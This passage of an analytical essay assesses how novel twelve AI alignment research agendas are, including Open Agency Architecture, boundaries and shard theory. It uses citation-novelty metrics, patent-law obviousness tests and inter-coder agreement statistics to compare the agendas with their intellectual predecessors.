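Shai and his colleagues applied one theory from physics almost unchanged. Agendas that combine several ideas from different sources are the hardest to classify. Almost every agenda has older parts, so a judge who looks only at the parts will find almost nothing new. Counting any unpublished combination as new would admit every agenda, and most unpublished combinations are pointless. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was worth publishing, but a link between fish oil and the trapezoidal rule would not be. Boden's requirement that the connection be intelligible excludes only the most absurd combinations.

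Outside alignment, researchers who study citations try to judge whether a combination is new by measuring how unusual it is, while patent examiners consider whether a competent person had a reason to make it.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, scored the combinations in 17.9 million papers. When a paper cites two others, it also pairs the journals they appeared in. The score for a pair of journals is

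*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The observed number is how often that year's papers cited the two journals together. The researchers found the expected number by swapping citations at random among all the papers, without changing how many each paper gave or received in any year. They call a pair novel if its score is negative, which means it appears less often than expected by chance.

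Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017), in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, illustrate the method with a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones. Ten of its references are in the database, which makes 45 pairs. That year's papers cited one pair of journals, *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*, together 2,226 times. The average over ten shuffled databases was 3,779, with a standard deviation of about 63. The pair's score is (2,226 − 3,779)/63, or about −25, so it counts as novel. *Nature* and the *Journal of Climate* were cited together 2,720 times, but the shuffled average was only 1,392, with a standard deviation of about 28. That pair scores about 47 and counts as conventional.

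Uzzi and colleagues then classified each paper by its median score and by whether at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance. They called a paper a hit if it was among the most cited 5 per cent after eight years. Papers with both a highly conventional median and this share of rare pairs were hits 9.11 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.82 per cent for papers with only the conventional median, 5.33 per cent for papers with only the rare pairs, and 2.05 per cent for papers with neither. The group with both was the smallest, at 6.7 per cent of papers.

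This is good evidence that a few unusual pairings in otherwise familiar work go with heavy citation, but it is generous to call a pair "novel" when it occurred 2,226 times in one year. *Bias against Novelty in Science* uses a stricter measure, which counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and allows for how hard each pair was to make. Both measures use journals to stand in for ideas. *Nature* publishes research on every science, so its name reveals little about which ideas an author combined. When Boyack and Klavans ran a similar analysis on a different database, three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4 per cent of all atypical combinations.

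The method works especially badly for forum posts, where many alignment agendas first appeared, because the database covers only journals. It also leaves out references to books. A post with three links has only three pairs, too few for a median and a lowest tenth to mean much. If the forum were added to the database as a journal, a post that linked only to other posts would pair the forum with itself. A journal paired with itself can score as highly conventional, as *Monthly Weather Review* does with 3,253. A post that joined economics to neuroscience could therefore look extremely conventional just because its author had learned about both on the forum.

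### Anticipation and obviousness

Patent examiners judge combinations in two stages, starting with a check for *anticipation*, which in patent law means a complete match and not the partial overlap Merton meant. According to the USPTO's *2131 Anticipation* (2017), part of the American patent office's manual for examiners, "each and every element" of the claimed invention must be in "a single prior art reference", expressly or inherently. *Chapter §7.02 Anticipation*, from a treatise on patent law, adds that the source must arrange the elements as the claim does. An invention whose parts are split between two sources is still new, though it may be obvious. Another passage of the manual, which the patent firm BlueIron IP reprints, says the source need not use the same terminology, so renaming an invention doesn't make it new.

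Patent examiners may use a second document to interpret the first. The USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018) gives an example in which one source, Martinez, describes reducing inflammation with the drug indomethacin, and another, Henley, shows that the drug does this by blocking the production of prostaglandins. A claim to using enough indomethacin to block prostaglandin production is not new, because Martinez's dose already did that. Research needs a different rule, since finding out how a drug works is a contribution even if doctors have prescribed it for years.

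An invention that passes the first stage can fail the second. The U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter* bars patents on inventions that "as a whole" would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field before the application. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007), Teleflex held the licence for an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent by Asano described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and one by Smith explained that a sensor should go on a part that doesn't move, to protect its wires. The Court held that the combination was obvious because carmakers were switching to computer-controlled throttles, which need a sensor, and a competent designer would have seen the benefit of adding one to Asano's pedal.

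A lower court had disagreed, partly because Asano's design was meant to solve a different problem, which was to keep constant the force needed to press the pedal. The Supreme Court answered that familiar things may have obvious uses beyond their main purpose. But it warned that showing each part was already known doesn't prove a combination obvious, because nearly all inventions use known parts.

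The Court compared two of its older cases. In 1966 it had sided with an inventor named Adams, whose battery used known materials, because earlier publications had warned against his type of electrodes and the parts worked together unexpectedly well. In 1969 it had rejected a patent on a paving machine with a heater attached, because the heater and the paver each did only what they would have done separately.

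The USPTO's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) confirms that examiners still follow the 2007 decision. They can use only sources that are from the same field or reasonably relevant to the problem, and they have to explain their reasoning rather than rely on "common sense" alone.

The single-source rule works well for research. It resembles the requirement that one source supply both the question and a similar answer before an agenda as a whole meets the second threshold. Examiners' duty to give reasons is also worth copying, because anyone can put two old papers side by side and call the connection obvious afterwards, and the Court warned about such hindsight.

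Obviousness is harder to apply. The law has a strong reason to refuse patents on obvious inventions, because a patent stops other people from using something they would soon have thought of anyway, whereas calling an agenda new takes nothing from anybody. Ordinary knowledge in the field is also hard to define, since some alignment researchers in 2022 came from pure mathematics and others from neuroscience. And Adams could show that his battery worked, while most alignment theory is untried. If an agenda is untried, a falsifiable claim that doesn't follow from any one of its parts is a reasonable substitute for an unexpected result. The origin records below therefore have an extra column for the join between the parts.

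### Open Agency Architecture and Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. AI systems would help build a detailed model of the world that people can understand, and people would write a formal specification of what must not happen. A planner would then propose plans for achieving useful goals, and each plan would have to pass a check against the model and the specification before anyone carried it out. In 2024 Dalrymple and many co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a more general version as Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which must produce either a proof that the system meets the specification within the model or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

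Computer scientists have proved properties of programs since the 1960s. In 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, described verification as checking that a system *S*, operating in an environment *E*, has a property Φ. *E* and Φ correspond to the world model and the specification, so one source about AI already contained all three components. A year later, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described "shields", which use a specification and a simplified model of the environment to block unsafe actions by a learning system. Within alignment, Steve Omohundro had proposed by 2014 that developers use mathematical proof to keep AI systems within safe limits, and let those systems help build more powerful ones.

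Another part of the plan divides work among systems with limited jobs instead of relying on a single powerful agent. The closest source for this part is Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler published it in January 2019, in the gap year, so it narrowly fails to count as a root.

By the standard of the pedal case, the combination is obvious, because a verifier is useless without a model and a specification. Dalrymple added a conjecture about scale, that a set of conditions simple enough for people to understand, checked against a good enough model of the world, could rule out catastrophe. If so, people could use plans from a planner they don't trust, without first formalising everything they value. The conjecture doesn't follow from successfully verifying a small controller, or from Drexler's division of labour. Gavin pointed out that Dalrymple's agenda also has the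 advantage of not depending on eliciting latent knowledge, though it does depend on solving the problem of ontology.

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Gavin lists Nate Soares as a critic of the architecture. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues in detail against strong guarantees. He says that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model people or living cells accurately enough to prove what will happen to them. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The proof then guarantees only that the overall chance of disaster is at most about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times higher than one in a million.

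Supporters answer that the model can represent its own uncertainty, and that operators can switch to a safe backup when observations contradict the model. This would help with errors that become visible early enough for them to switch. The critics' objection also matters for judging novelty, because it applies most strongly to the new part of the agenda.

| | Problem | Approach | Machinery | Join |
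|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2022 | Use very capable AI without having to trust it | Carry out only plans that pass a formal check | World models, specifications and proofs | All of these together, for the world at large |
| Earliest source in alignment | Omohundro, by 2014 | Omohundro, by 2014 | Omohundro, by 2014, in outline | Drexler, 2019, for separate roles only (gap year) |
| Earliest source outside alignment | Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | Program verification, 1960s; shields, 2017, for learning systems | Program verification, 1960s | Seshia and colleagues, 2016 |
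| Did the authors know it? | Yes by 2024, when Omohundro and Seshia were co-authors | The same; unclear for shields | Yes | Yes by 2024, unclear for the first text |
| What remains | Nothing | Using AI to build the world model | Nothing in the first text | The conjecture that simple conditions are enough |

Since Seshia and his co-authors supplied both the question and a similar answer, the agenda as a whole meets the second threshold.

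### Boundaries

Andrew Critch began a series of posts on boundaries in July 2022, arguing that game theory lacked a concept for what a cell's membrane and a country's border have in common. Gavin summarised the aim as formalising one piece of morality, the causal separation between agents and their environment. An AI system that respected this separation would leave people's bodies, minds and institutions alone unless it had permission to interfere.

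One part comes from bargaining theory. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises

(*x* − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*y* − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

where *x* and *y* are what they get from an agreement, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are what they get without one. If two people are dividing $100 and both get nothing without a deal, each receives $50. Now suppose that the first can credibly threaten to destroy $40 of the second's property if they don't agree. The product becomes *x*(140 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 70, so the threat is worth $20. Nash's formula can't settle whether such a threat should count.

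Critch suggested that boundaries could set the starting point for bargaining, which would be what happens when everyone respects everyone else's boundary. Destroying property crosses a boundary, so the threat to do it no longer affects the bargaining, and the split returns to $50 each.

In October 2022 he gave boundaries a mathematical form, using *Markov blankets*. Judea Pearl introduced these in 1988 as a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Karl Friston applied them to living things in 2013 and divided the blanket into sensory and active parts. Critch likewise divided the world into an interior *V*, an active boundary *A*, a passive boundary *P* and an environment *E*. He measured violations by the flow of information. With a prime for the next moment, infiltration is

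*I*(*V*′, *A*′; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

Infiltration is the information about the environment that gets inside without passing through the passive boundary. If someone learns the result of a coin toss by looking at the coin, the infiltration is zero. If a surgeon uses an electrode to set one of that person's memories according to the toss, the infiltration is one bit.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are another source. They represent an agent and its environment as two sets of options that together determine what happens, so the same world can be divided in several ways. Garrabrant published them in October 2020, too late for them to be a root.

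Neither Nash nor Friston had claimed that a physical separation between agents determines where fair bargaining should begin, but philosophers had come much closer. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a line around them in moral space, and discussed when others may cross it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that fair bargaining has to start from a position that nobody reached by making others worse off. Gauthier's condition excludes the $40 threat for much the same reason as Critch's does. Critch's main addition is a way of locating the boundary by measuring information.

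In 2023, Gavin estimated that one person was working on the agenda full-time, and he named no critics of it. That November, Abram Demski argued that the boundaries of agents aren't Markov blankets. A Markov blanket surrounds a fixed set of variables, but an agent can move, so which physical variables are inside it depends on what happens. Readers suggested defining variables that travel with the agent, and Demski added a qualification to his title.

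The measure of infiltration also counts a lie as no violation, because the lie enters through the eyes or ears, but counts life-saving surgery as a serious one. Adding a condition about consent would help with the surgery, but then much of the moral judgment would depend on consent, when it was supposed to depend on the boundary.

| | Problem | Approach | Machinery | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2022 | Define what it means for agents to leave each other alone | Make boundaries a basic concept in theories of how agents interact | Bargaining theory, with Markov blankets added three months later | Let boundaries fix the starting point for bargaining |
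| Earliest source in alignment | *Embedded Agency*, 2018, as a theme only | None found in the sources compared here | None found in the sources compared here | None found in the sources compared here |
| Earliest source outside alignment | Nozick, 1974 | Nozick, 1974, in prose | Nash, 1950; Pearl, 1988; Friston, 2013 | Gauthier, 1986, in prose |
| Did the author know it? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
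| What remains | The use in alignment | A mathematical form | Measures of information crossing the boundary | Locating the starting point from physical facts |

Gauthier asked how agents with different interests should deal with each other and gave a similar answer, so the agenda as a whole meets the second threshold. A judge who requires some mathematics in the earlier answer would say the agenda meets only the first, as with Boyd and natural abstractions.

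### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 to explain how people get their values, and hoped it would also help researchers shape the values of AI systems. In their main example, a baby happens to drink some juice and the sugar triggers a reward in its brain. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the drink, making them more likely to run the next time the baby sees juice. Repeated episodes produce a *shard*, an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations.

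A mature mind contains many shards, which compete over what to do. Suppose one of a child's shards adds 3 points to any plan that ends with juice, and another, formed by parental approval, adds 5 points to asking first, but only if a parent is in the room. The child asks when a parent is there and grabs the juice otherwise.

The idea that rewards strengthen behaviour goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments on animals in the 1890s. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected reinforcement learning with neuroscience by showing that certain dopamine neurons respond as if they were signalling errors in predicted reward. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents in 1986. Within alignment, Jan Kulveit's December 2018 post on minds made of several agents had already combined such a model with a theory of the brain, though the theory was about prediction,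 not reward.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie had combined the ideas of reward and a divided mind even earlier. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) he described a person as a population of "interests" that form around different rewards and bargain with each other over behaviour. Pope and Turner disagree with him on an important point, since their juice shard steers towards juice whether or not reward follows, while Ainslie's interests compete for reward. But the psychologist Gordon Allport had already argued in 1937 that motives can become independent of what first produced them, as when a retired sailor still longs for the sea.

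These sources lack a claim about training machines. If reward shapes an AI system's values without becoming its goal, even an imperfect reward might produce some influences that favour people, and those might keep a share of control as the system became more capable. Gavin described the resulting programme as a search for training methods that make this more likely. The claim needs all the parts, because reinforcement learning alone gives no reason to expect several lasting values, and the idea of a divided mind doesn't explain how to influence which values it contains.

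Gavin lists five critics, including Geoffrey Miller and Nate Soares. Miller, a psychologist, objected in 2022 that twin studies find human values substantially heritable, which fits badly with a theory that people learn most of their values from experience. This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the theory, but a weaker version can allow for heritability, because genes could affect which experiences the brain rewards and how quickly it learns from them.

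Soares objected that an AI system's values would change as it became smarter and thought about itself, so a shard with influence during training might later lose it or end up pursuing something else. The child in the juice example shows how this could happen, because one shard's influence disappears when the parent leaves. Shard theorists can reply that a reflective system would try to preserve what it cares about, but nobody has shown which shards would keep their influence.

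The theory has led to experiments. In 2023 Turner and several collaborators examined a network trained to find cheese in a maze. They found parts of it that tracked the cheese's position, and they could redirect it by editing its internal activity. Its behaviour depended on both the cheese and the top right corner, and the balance between them varied with the maze. That fits a picture of several influences that depend on the situation, but other accounts of why training produces unintended goals also allow for it, and a maze-solver can't reflect on its values.

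| | Problem | Approach | Machinery | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2022 | Explain how training gives a system its values | Study how rewards form human values and apply the lessons to AI | Reinforcement learning and neuroscience, used informally | Many values, each formed by reward and active in particular situations |
| Earliest source in alignment | Yudkowsky, 2007, on evolution producing drives other than reproduction | Kulveit, 2018, in part | None needed | Kulveit, 2018, with prediction in place of reward |
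| Earliest source outside alignment | Allport, 1937, for people | Ainslie, 1992, for people | Thorndike, 1890s; Schultz and colleagues, 1997 | Ainslie, 1992 |
| Did the authors know it? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes for reinforcement learning and neuroscience in general | Unclear |
| What remains | The application to AI | Choosing training methods by the shards they would produce | Nothing | The claim that imperfect rewards could still produce lasting human-friendly values |

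Ainslie explained how reward gives one person several competing motives, and Pope and Turner explain this similarly in their account of human values. The agenda as a whole therefore meets the second threshold, unless the judge requires the earlier source to be about machines.

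## Counting the same twelve agendas under six rules

Shard theory counts as new only if its sources have to be about machines, because George Ainslie's account of human motives could otherwise count as an earlier source. The origins of several other agendas are similarly ambiguous, so counting how many of the twelve are new requires choosing a rule first. Six rules cover most of what people seem to mean by "new".

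| Rule | An agenda counts as new if |
|---|---|
| Name | its name and its founding text both date from 2020 or later |
| Field | no alignment text from before 2019 has the same problem and the same approach |
| Any discipline | neither its approach nor its machinery has a source from before 2019 in any field |
| Problem | nobody had posed its problem before 2019 |
| Combination | nobody had joined its parts before 2019 |
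| Remainder | a specific claim, theorem or method is left after we credit every earlier source |

Some of the wording has to be more exact before the rules can be applied. The field, any-discipline, problem and combination rules use the middle of the three closeness thresholds (same question, similar answer). The name rule needs only dates. Under the remainder rule, an earlier source cancels a claim only if it contains the same claim, and "specific" means definite enough for someone to try to prove, test or carry out.

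The "parts" in the combination rule are the problem and the approach. An agenda fails the rule only if a single earlier source contains both. I leave machinery out because if it counted as a part, anyone could turn an old idea into a new combination by adding a recent tool.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are this reference's own coding of the twelve origin records. No second coder has checked them. A question mark means a careful judge could decide the other way.

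| Agenda | Name | Field | Any discipline | Problem | Combination | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | New | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |
| QACI | New | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |
| Scientist AI | New | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |
| Finite factored sets | New | New | Old | Old | New | New |
| Natural abstractions | New | New | Old | Old | Old? | New |
| Heuristic arguments | New? | New | Old | Old? | New | New |
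| Infra-Bayesianism | New | New? | Old | Old | New? | New |
| Developmental interpretability | New | New | Old | New? | New | New |
| Computational mechanics | New? | New | Old | Old | Old | New |
| Open Agency Architecture | New | Old | Old | Old | Old | New? |
| Boundaries | New | New | Old | Old | Old? | New |
| Shard theory | New | New? | Old | Old? | Old? | New? |
| **Number new, out of 12** | **12** | **8** | **0** | **1** | **4** | **12** |

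All twelve pass the name rule because the list includes only agendas first stated since 2020. Two of the passes are doubtful, because physicists were already using "computational mechanics" for their theory by 2001, and mathematicians have talked about heuristic arguments since long before then.

Under the field rule, four agendas change from new to old because somebody in alignment had already published both the problem and a similar approach. Paul Christiano's work on informed oversight in 2016 preceded eliciting latent knowledge, and his work on indirect normativity in 2012 preceded QACI. Holden Karnofsky had written about tool AI before Scientist AI, and Steve Omohundro had written about using proofs to keep AI systems within safe limits before Open Agency Architecture.

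Natural abstractions, computational mechanics, boundaries and shard theory count as new under the field rule but not under the combination rule, because their closest predecessors are in philosophy, psychology and psychiatry rather than in alignment. A judge who reads only alignment research would call all four new.

That leaves finite factored sets, heuristic arguments, infra-Bayesianism and developmental interpretability, each of which paired a problem with an approach that no earlier source had used on it. Only developmental interpretability also passes the problem rule, and only if its problem is described narrowly as catching dangerous traits while they are forming. It fails the any-discipline rule because Sumio Watanabe had developed its mathematics by 2009. Every other agenda fails that rule too. The rule is severe because one old tool disqualifies an agenda even if its approach is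 entirely new.

Under the remainder rule, all twelve are new again. Even QACI, which adds the least, has its own method for locating a person through two files. The rule is easy to pass, but Mary Tai's paper on glucose curves would fail because it adds nothing to the trapezoidal rule.

### Which rules imply others

The counts of eight, four, one and zero are related, because some of the rules are stronger versions of others.

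An agenda that passes the problem rule also passes the combination rule, because if nobody had posed the problem before 2019, nobody could have joined it to an approach. An agenda that passes the any-discipline rule also passes the combination rule, because an approach with no earlier source can't have been part of an earlier combination. Any agenda that passes the combination rule also passes the field rule, because if no text in any field had joined the problem to the approach, no alignment text had.

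The reverse implications don't hold. Boundaries passes the field rule but fails the combination rule. Finite factored sets pass the combination rule but fail the problem rule, because Chalupka and colleagues had already posed the problem. The problem rule and the any-discipline rule don't imply each other either. Developmental interpretability passes the problem rule but fails the any-discipline rule, while a completely original method for a familiar problem would pass the any-discipline rule but fail the problem rule.

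The name rule is nearly independent of the other rules, because a new name doesn't show whether the content is new. By contrast, an agenda with a founding text from before 2019 would fail the field rule, since that text would contain the problem and the approach.

QACI, Scientist AI and two other agendas pass the remainder rule but none of the stronger rules. An agenda can also pass the combination rule without leaving a remainder. For example, a paper could be the first to link fish oil to the trapezoidal rule but make no specific claim about the link.

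Coders can use these relations to catch mistakes. A coder who uses one closeness threshold throughout contradicts themselves if they mark an agenda as new under the combination rule and old under the field rule. The relations depend on how we define "parts". If an earlier source had to contain the machinery as well, natural abstractions, computational mechanics and Scientist AI would all become new combinations, and the count would rise from four to seven. Scientist AI would then be new under the combination rule but old under the field rule, so being new under the first would no longer imply being new under the second.

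### Recounting with other choices

Each verdict depends on choices that someone else might have made differently. Psychologists address this problem with multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* recommends running an analysis on every reasonable version of the data instead of picking one, and *Visualizing vastness* describes the aim as comparing the author's preferred estimate with the range of defensible ones. The method suits choices that Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe as often defensible but seldom based on strong theory. For example, there are reasons to prefer the middle closeness threshold, but no theory of novelty requires it.

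The table shows what happens to the counts when one choice changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Rule | First count | Same theme is enough | Same result or construction needed | Doubtful verdicts reversed | 2019 work admitted | Related agendas merged (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 12 | – | – | 10–12 | 11–12 | 9 |
| Field | 8 | 0 | 11 | 6–8 | 7–8 | 6–7 |
| Any discipline | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
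| Problem | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0–3 | 1 | 1 |
| Combination | 4 | 0 | 11 | 3–7 | 4 | 2–3 |
| Remainder | 12 | – | – | 10–12 | 12 | 9 |

At the loosest closeness threshold, no agenda counts as new under any of the four rules that use one. *Embedded Agency* alone would make both finite factored sets and boundaries old, although it contains neither.

At the strictest threshold, QACI is the only agenda that fails the field and combination rules, because Christiano's 2012 proposal had already defined the goal by the same construction. Seven agendas have new problems at this threshold: eliciting latent knowledge, finite factored sets, natural abstractions, heuristic arguments, developmental interpretability, boundaries and shard theory. Some of these problems differ from older ones only in subject. Shard theorists, for instance, ask how trained systems come by their motives, as Gordon Allport asked about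 people.

Three agendas pass even the any-discipline rule at the strictest threshold: finite factored sets, heuristic arguments and infra-Bayesianism. For the first two, the older sources contain only special cases. The sets of probabilities that economists used from 1989 are also a special case of infra-Bayesianism's a-measures, with the weight fixed at one and the offset at zero. Whether infra-Bayesianism should pass is arguable, since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had an equivalent way of updating by 1993.

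Thirteen of the 72 verdicts are doubtful and carry a question mark. Reversing any one of them changes the count for its rule by one. The low end of each range in the table is the count of new agendas if all of that rule's doubtful "new" verdicts are reversed, and the high end is the count if all its doubtful "old" verdicts are reversed. The combination rule has the widest range, three to seven. Under that rule, natural abstractions and boundaries become new if an answer in prose can't anticipate one in mathematics, and shard theory becomes new if the earlier source has to be about machines. Infra-Bayesianism becomes old if Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting is close enough to count.

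Shard theory has four of the 13 question marks, more than any other agenda. Its claims are fairly loose and its predecessors are all about people or evolution, so the threshold matters at almost every step. Its verdict under the remainder rule is doubtful because a judge may find the "could" too weak to test in its claim that imperfect rewards could still produce lasting values that favour people. The same problem affects Open Agency Architecture's conjecture that simple conditions, checked against a good enough model of the world, can rule out catastrophe, because nobody has said how good the model must be.

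**Work from 2019.** Admitting work from the gap year changes little. Eric Drexler's report of January 2019 would become a root for Open Agency Architecture, but that agenda already fails every rule the report could affect. Only the result for natural abstractions might change. John Wentworth posted preliminary notes on abstraction in December 2019, and a judge who found his later definition in them would call the agenda old under the field rule. The same judge might also date the agenda from those notes, which would take it off the list under the name rule too.

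**Merging.** Eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments shared one entry in the 2023 review, and the 2024 reviewers mentioned Scientist AI under Guaranteed safe AI, so each pair could become a single agenda. Infra-Bayesianism could rejoin the learning-theoretic agenda, which began in 2018 and therefore isn't a post-2019 agenda. That would leave nine agendas. Under the field and combination rules, the first pair joins an old agenda to a new one. If the pair counts as old, as in the lower figures in the table, the share that passes the field rule stays at 67 per cent and the share that passes the combination rule falls from 33 to 22 per cent. If it counts as new, the first share rises to 78 per cent and the second stays at 33 per cent.

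The closeness threshold affects the combination count far more than reversing doubtful verdicts does. The count ranges from zero to eleven depending on the threshold, while reversing doubtful verdicts changes it by at most three from its original value. Choosing a different rule at a fixed threshold can change the count by twelve, so two people who report different numbers of new agendas should compare rules and thresholds before they argue about any particular agenda. The count under the any-discipline rule is less sensitive to the threshold, rising from zero to only three at the strictest one.

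### Checking agreement between two coders

Recounting shows how much the numbers depend on one coder's choices, but not whether another coder would reach the same verdicts from the same instructions. Testing that would require two people to code the agendas separately and compare results.

Suppose they apply the combination rule and produce the following verdicts, which are invented for illustration.

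| | Second coder: new | Second coder: old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: new | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First coder: old | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The coders agree on nine of the twelve agendas, or 75 per cent. That sounds respectable, but both of them call most agendas old, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

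*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates *P*<sub>e</sub> by multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding the products. The first coder calls 4 of the 12 agendas new and the second calls 3 new, so by chance they would both say "new" in 4/12 × 3/12 of cases and both say "old" in 8/12 × 9/12. These add up to 0.583. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.583)/(1 − 0.583), or 0.40, which means the coders achieved 40 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

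A kappa of 0.40 is at the top of "fair" on the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers that scale too lenient for health research, puts 0.40 at the bottom of "weak", and advises placing little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. A somewhat lower standard may be enough for counting agendas, because the count doesn't affect anyone's medical treatment. Still, with three disagreements out of twelve, the coders should recheck the passages quoted in the origin records before publishing a total.

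Kappa gives odd results when nearly all the verdicts are the same, a problem that Moons and Vandervieren (2025) discuss at length in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. It is a serious problem for these rules. Suppose that under the any-discipline rule one coder calls all twelve agendas old and the other calls eleven old and one new. They agree on eleven of twelve, but chance agreement is also 11/12, so kappa is zero. If both call all twelve old, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The name and remainder rules have the same defect because every verdict under them is "new".

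One response is to average the observed agreement and the chance agreement over all six rules, then calculate a single kappa from the two averages. Moons and Vandervieren describe this pooled kappa and report that in a simulation it was usually closer to the true value than an average of separate kappas. It can be calculated even when some of the separate kappas are undefined, but a rule on which both coders give all twelve agendas the same verdict does not change it. If we pool the invented example with an any-discipline rule of this kind, observed agreement averages 0.875, chance agreement averages 0.792, and kappa is still 0.40. It is safer to also publish the raw agreement and both coders' verdicts for each rule.

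The instructions also have to fix the threshold. Suppose two coders know the same sources and read them in the same way, but one uses the middle threshold for the combination rule and the other uses the strictest. Going by the recounts above, the first would call four agendas new and the second eleven. They would agree on only five of the twelve, and kappa would be 0.09. Someone who saw only that figure might blame careless coding, although the disagreement came entirely from the difference in thresholds.

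If both coders start from finished origin records, kappa measures how consistently they apply the rules. Having each coder also search for earlier sources makes kappa reflect differences in their searches too, and will probably lower it, because one coder will find something the other has missed. This takes more work but is more informative, since an overlooked source can turn an agenda from new to old under almost any rule.

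### Why the counts have no margin of error

Four out of twelve is 33 per cent. A confidence interval around that figure would mean nothing, though the usual textbook formula would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 60 per cent.

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if we drew another sample from the same population in the same way. Nobody drew these twelve agendas at random, so there is no random draw to repeat. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, write that standard errors depend on random sampling as a matter of mathematical necessity. Researchers sometimes suppose that their cases are a random sample from some larger population that nobody has defined, but Berk and Freedman call inferences to such populations "imaginary."

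The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and these are not. Christiano worked on two of the twelve agendas and wrote the closest predecessor of a third. De Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises appears in the records of three agendas. Even mild dependence can make the calculated standard error much too small. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who were more likely to cite an offender if they had cited the previous one, and the true standard error was about 50 per cent larger than the usual formula gave.

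The alternative they describe is to treat the cases in hand as the whole population. There is then no sampling error to estimate, and the count does not apply to cases outside the list. The statement "Four of these twelve agendas pass the combination rule" can be wrong only if some of the verdicts are wrong. The ranges in the table of recounts are a better guide to such errors than a confidence interval, which assumes every verdict is correct.

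The same objection applies to an interval around kappa. For the invented example, McHugh's formula gives a standard error of 0.30 and an interval from about −0.19 to 0.99, or from worse than chance to almost perfect agreement. McHugh also recommends at least 30 comparisons.

To generalise, someone could code a random sample of agendas from a full list. An interval would then describe the rest of that list, but not the research its compilers left out. The existing lists are short enough that coding every entry would be simpler.

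### Choosing a rule to suit the purpose

The field rule is the closest fit for a funder looking for neglected ideas. If nobody in alignment has tried an approach, it hardly matters to the funder that Gilboa and Schmeidler published something similar in economics in 1989, and the older work may even be reassuring. Eight of the twelve agendas pass this rule at the middle threshold.

The rule isn't a complete test of neglect, because it compares an agenda with everything published in alignment before 2019, including ideas that people dropped long ago. Scientist AI fails the rule because tool AI came earlier, but if nobody else is trying to train such a system today, it may be what the funder wants. The funder therefore needs to combine the rule with information about current work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* opens with the point that nobody can improve an allocation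 of resources without knowing the current one. Its successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, aimed to show funders which work already had money and how much, but this proved difficult.

The name rule is the worst choice for a funder, because every agenda on this list would count as new under it and applicants have an obvious reason to rename their work.

Historians assigning credit should apply the any-discipline rule part by part. It counts none of the twelve agendas as new, which means that each owes credit to specific earlier people, whom the origin records identify. The combination rule then shows who first joined the parts, which is why Gauthier deserves a mention in the history of boundaries. Historians should avoid the loosest threshold, since it would credit anyone who had once touched on the subject. They also need to know whether the later authors knew the earlier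 work, which none of the six rules covers. Two agendas can get the same verdict under every rule even when one borrowed its central idea and the other reached it independently.

The remainder rule gives the same verdict on all twelve agendas, but it can still help a newcomer decide what to read, because the remainder shows which recent texts have no older substitute. A student of developmental interpretability can learn the geometry from Watanabe's book, but will need the 2023 paper by Edmund Lau and colleagues for the local learning coefficient. The problem rule helps with the order of reading, since eleven of the twelve problems are older than the agendas and the older statement is sometimes easier to start with. For example, someone who wants to understand why a system that only answers questions might still be dangerous could start with the 2012 debates about oracles and tools, then look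 at what Yoshua Bengio does differently.

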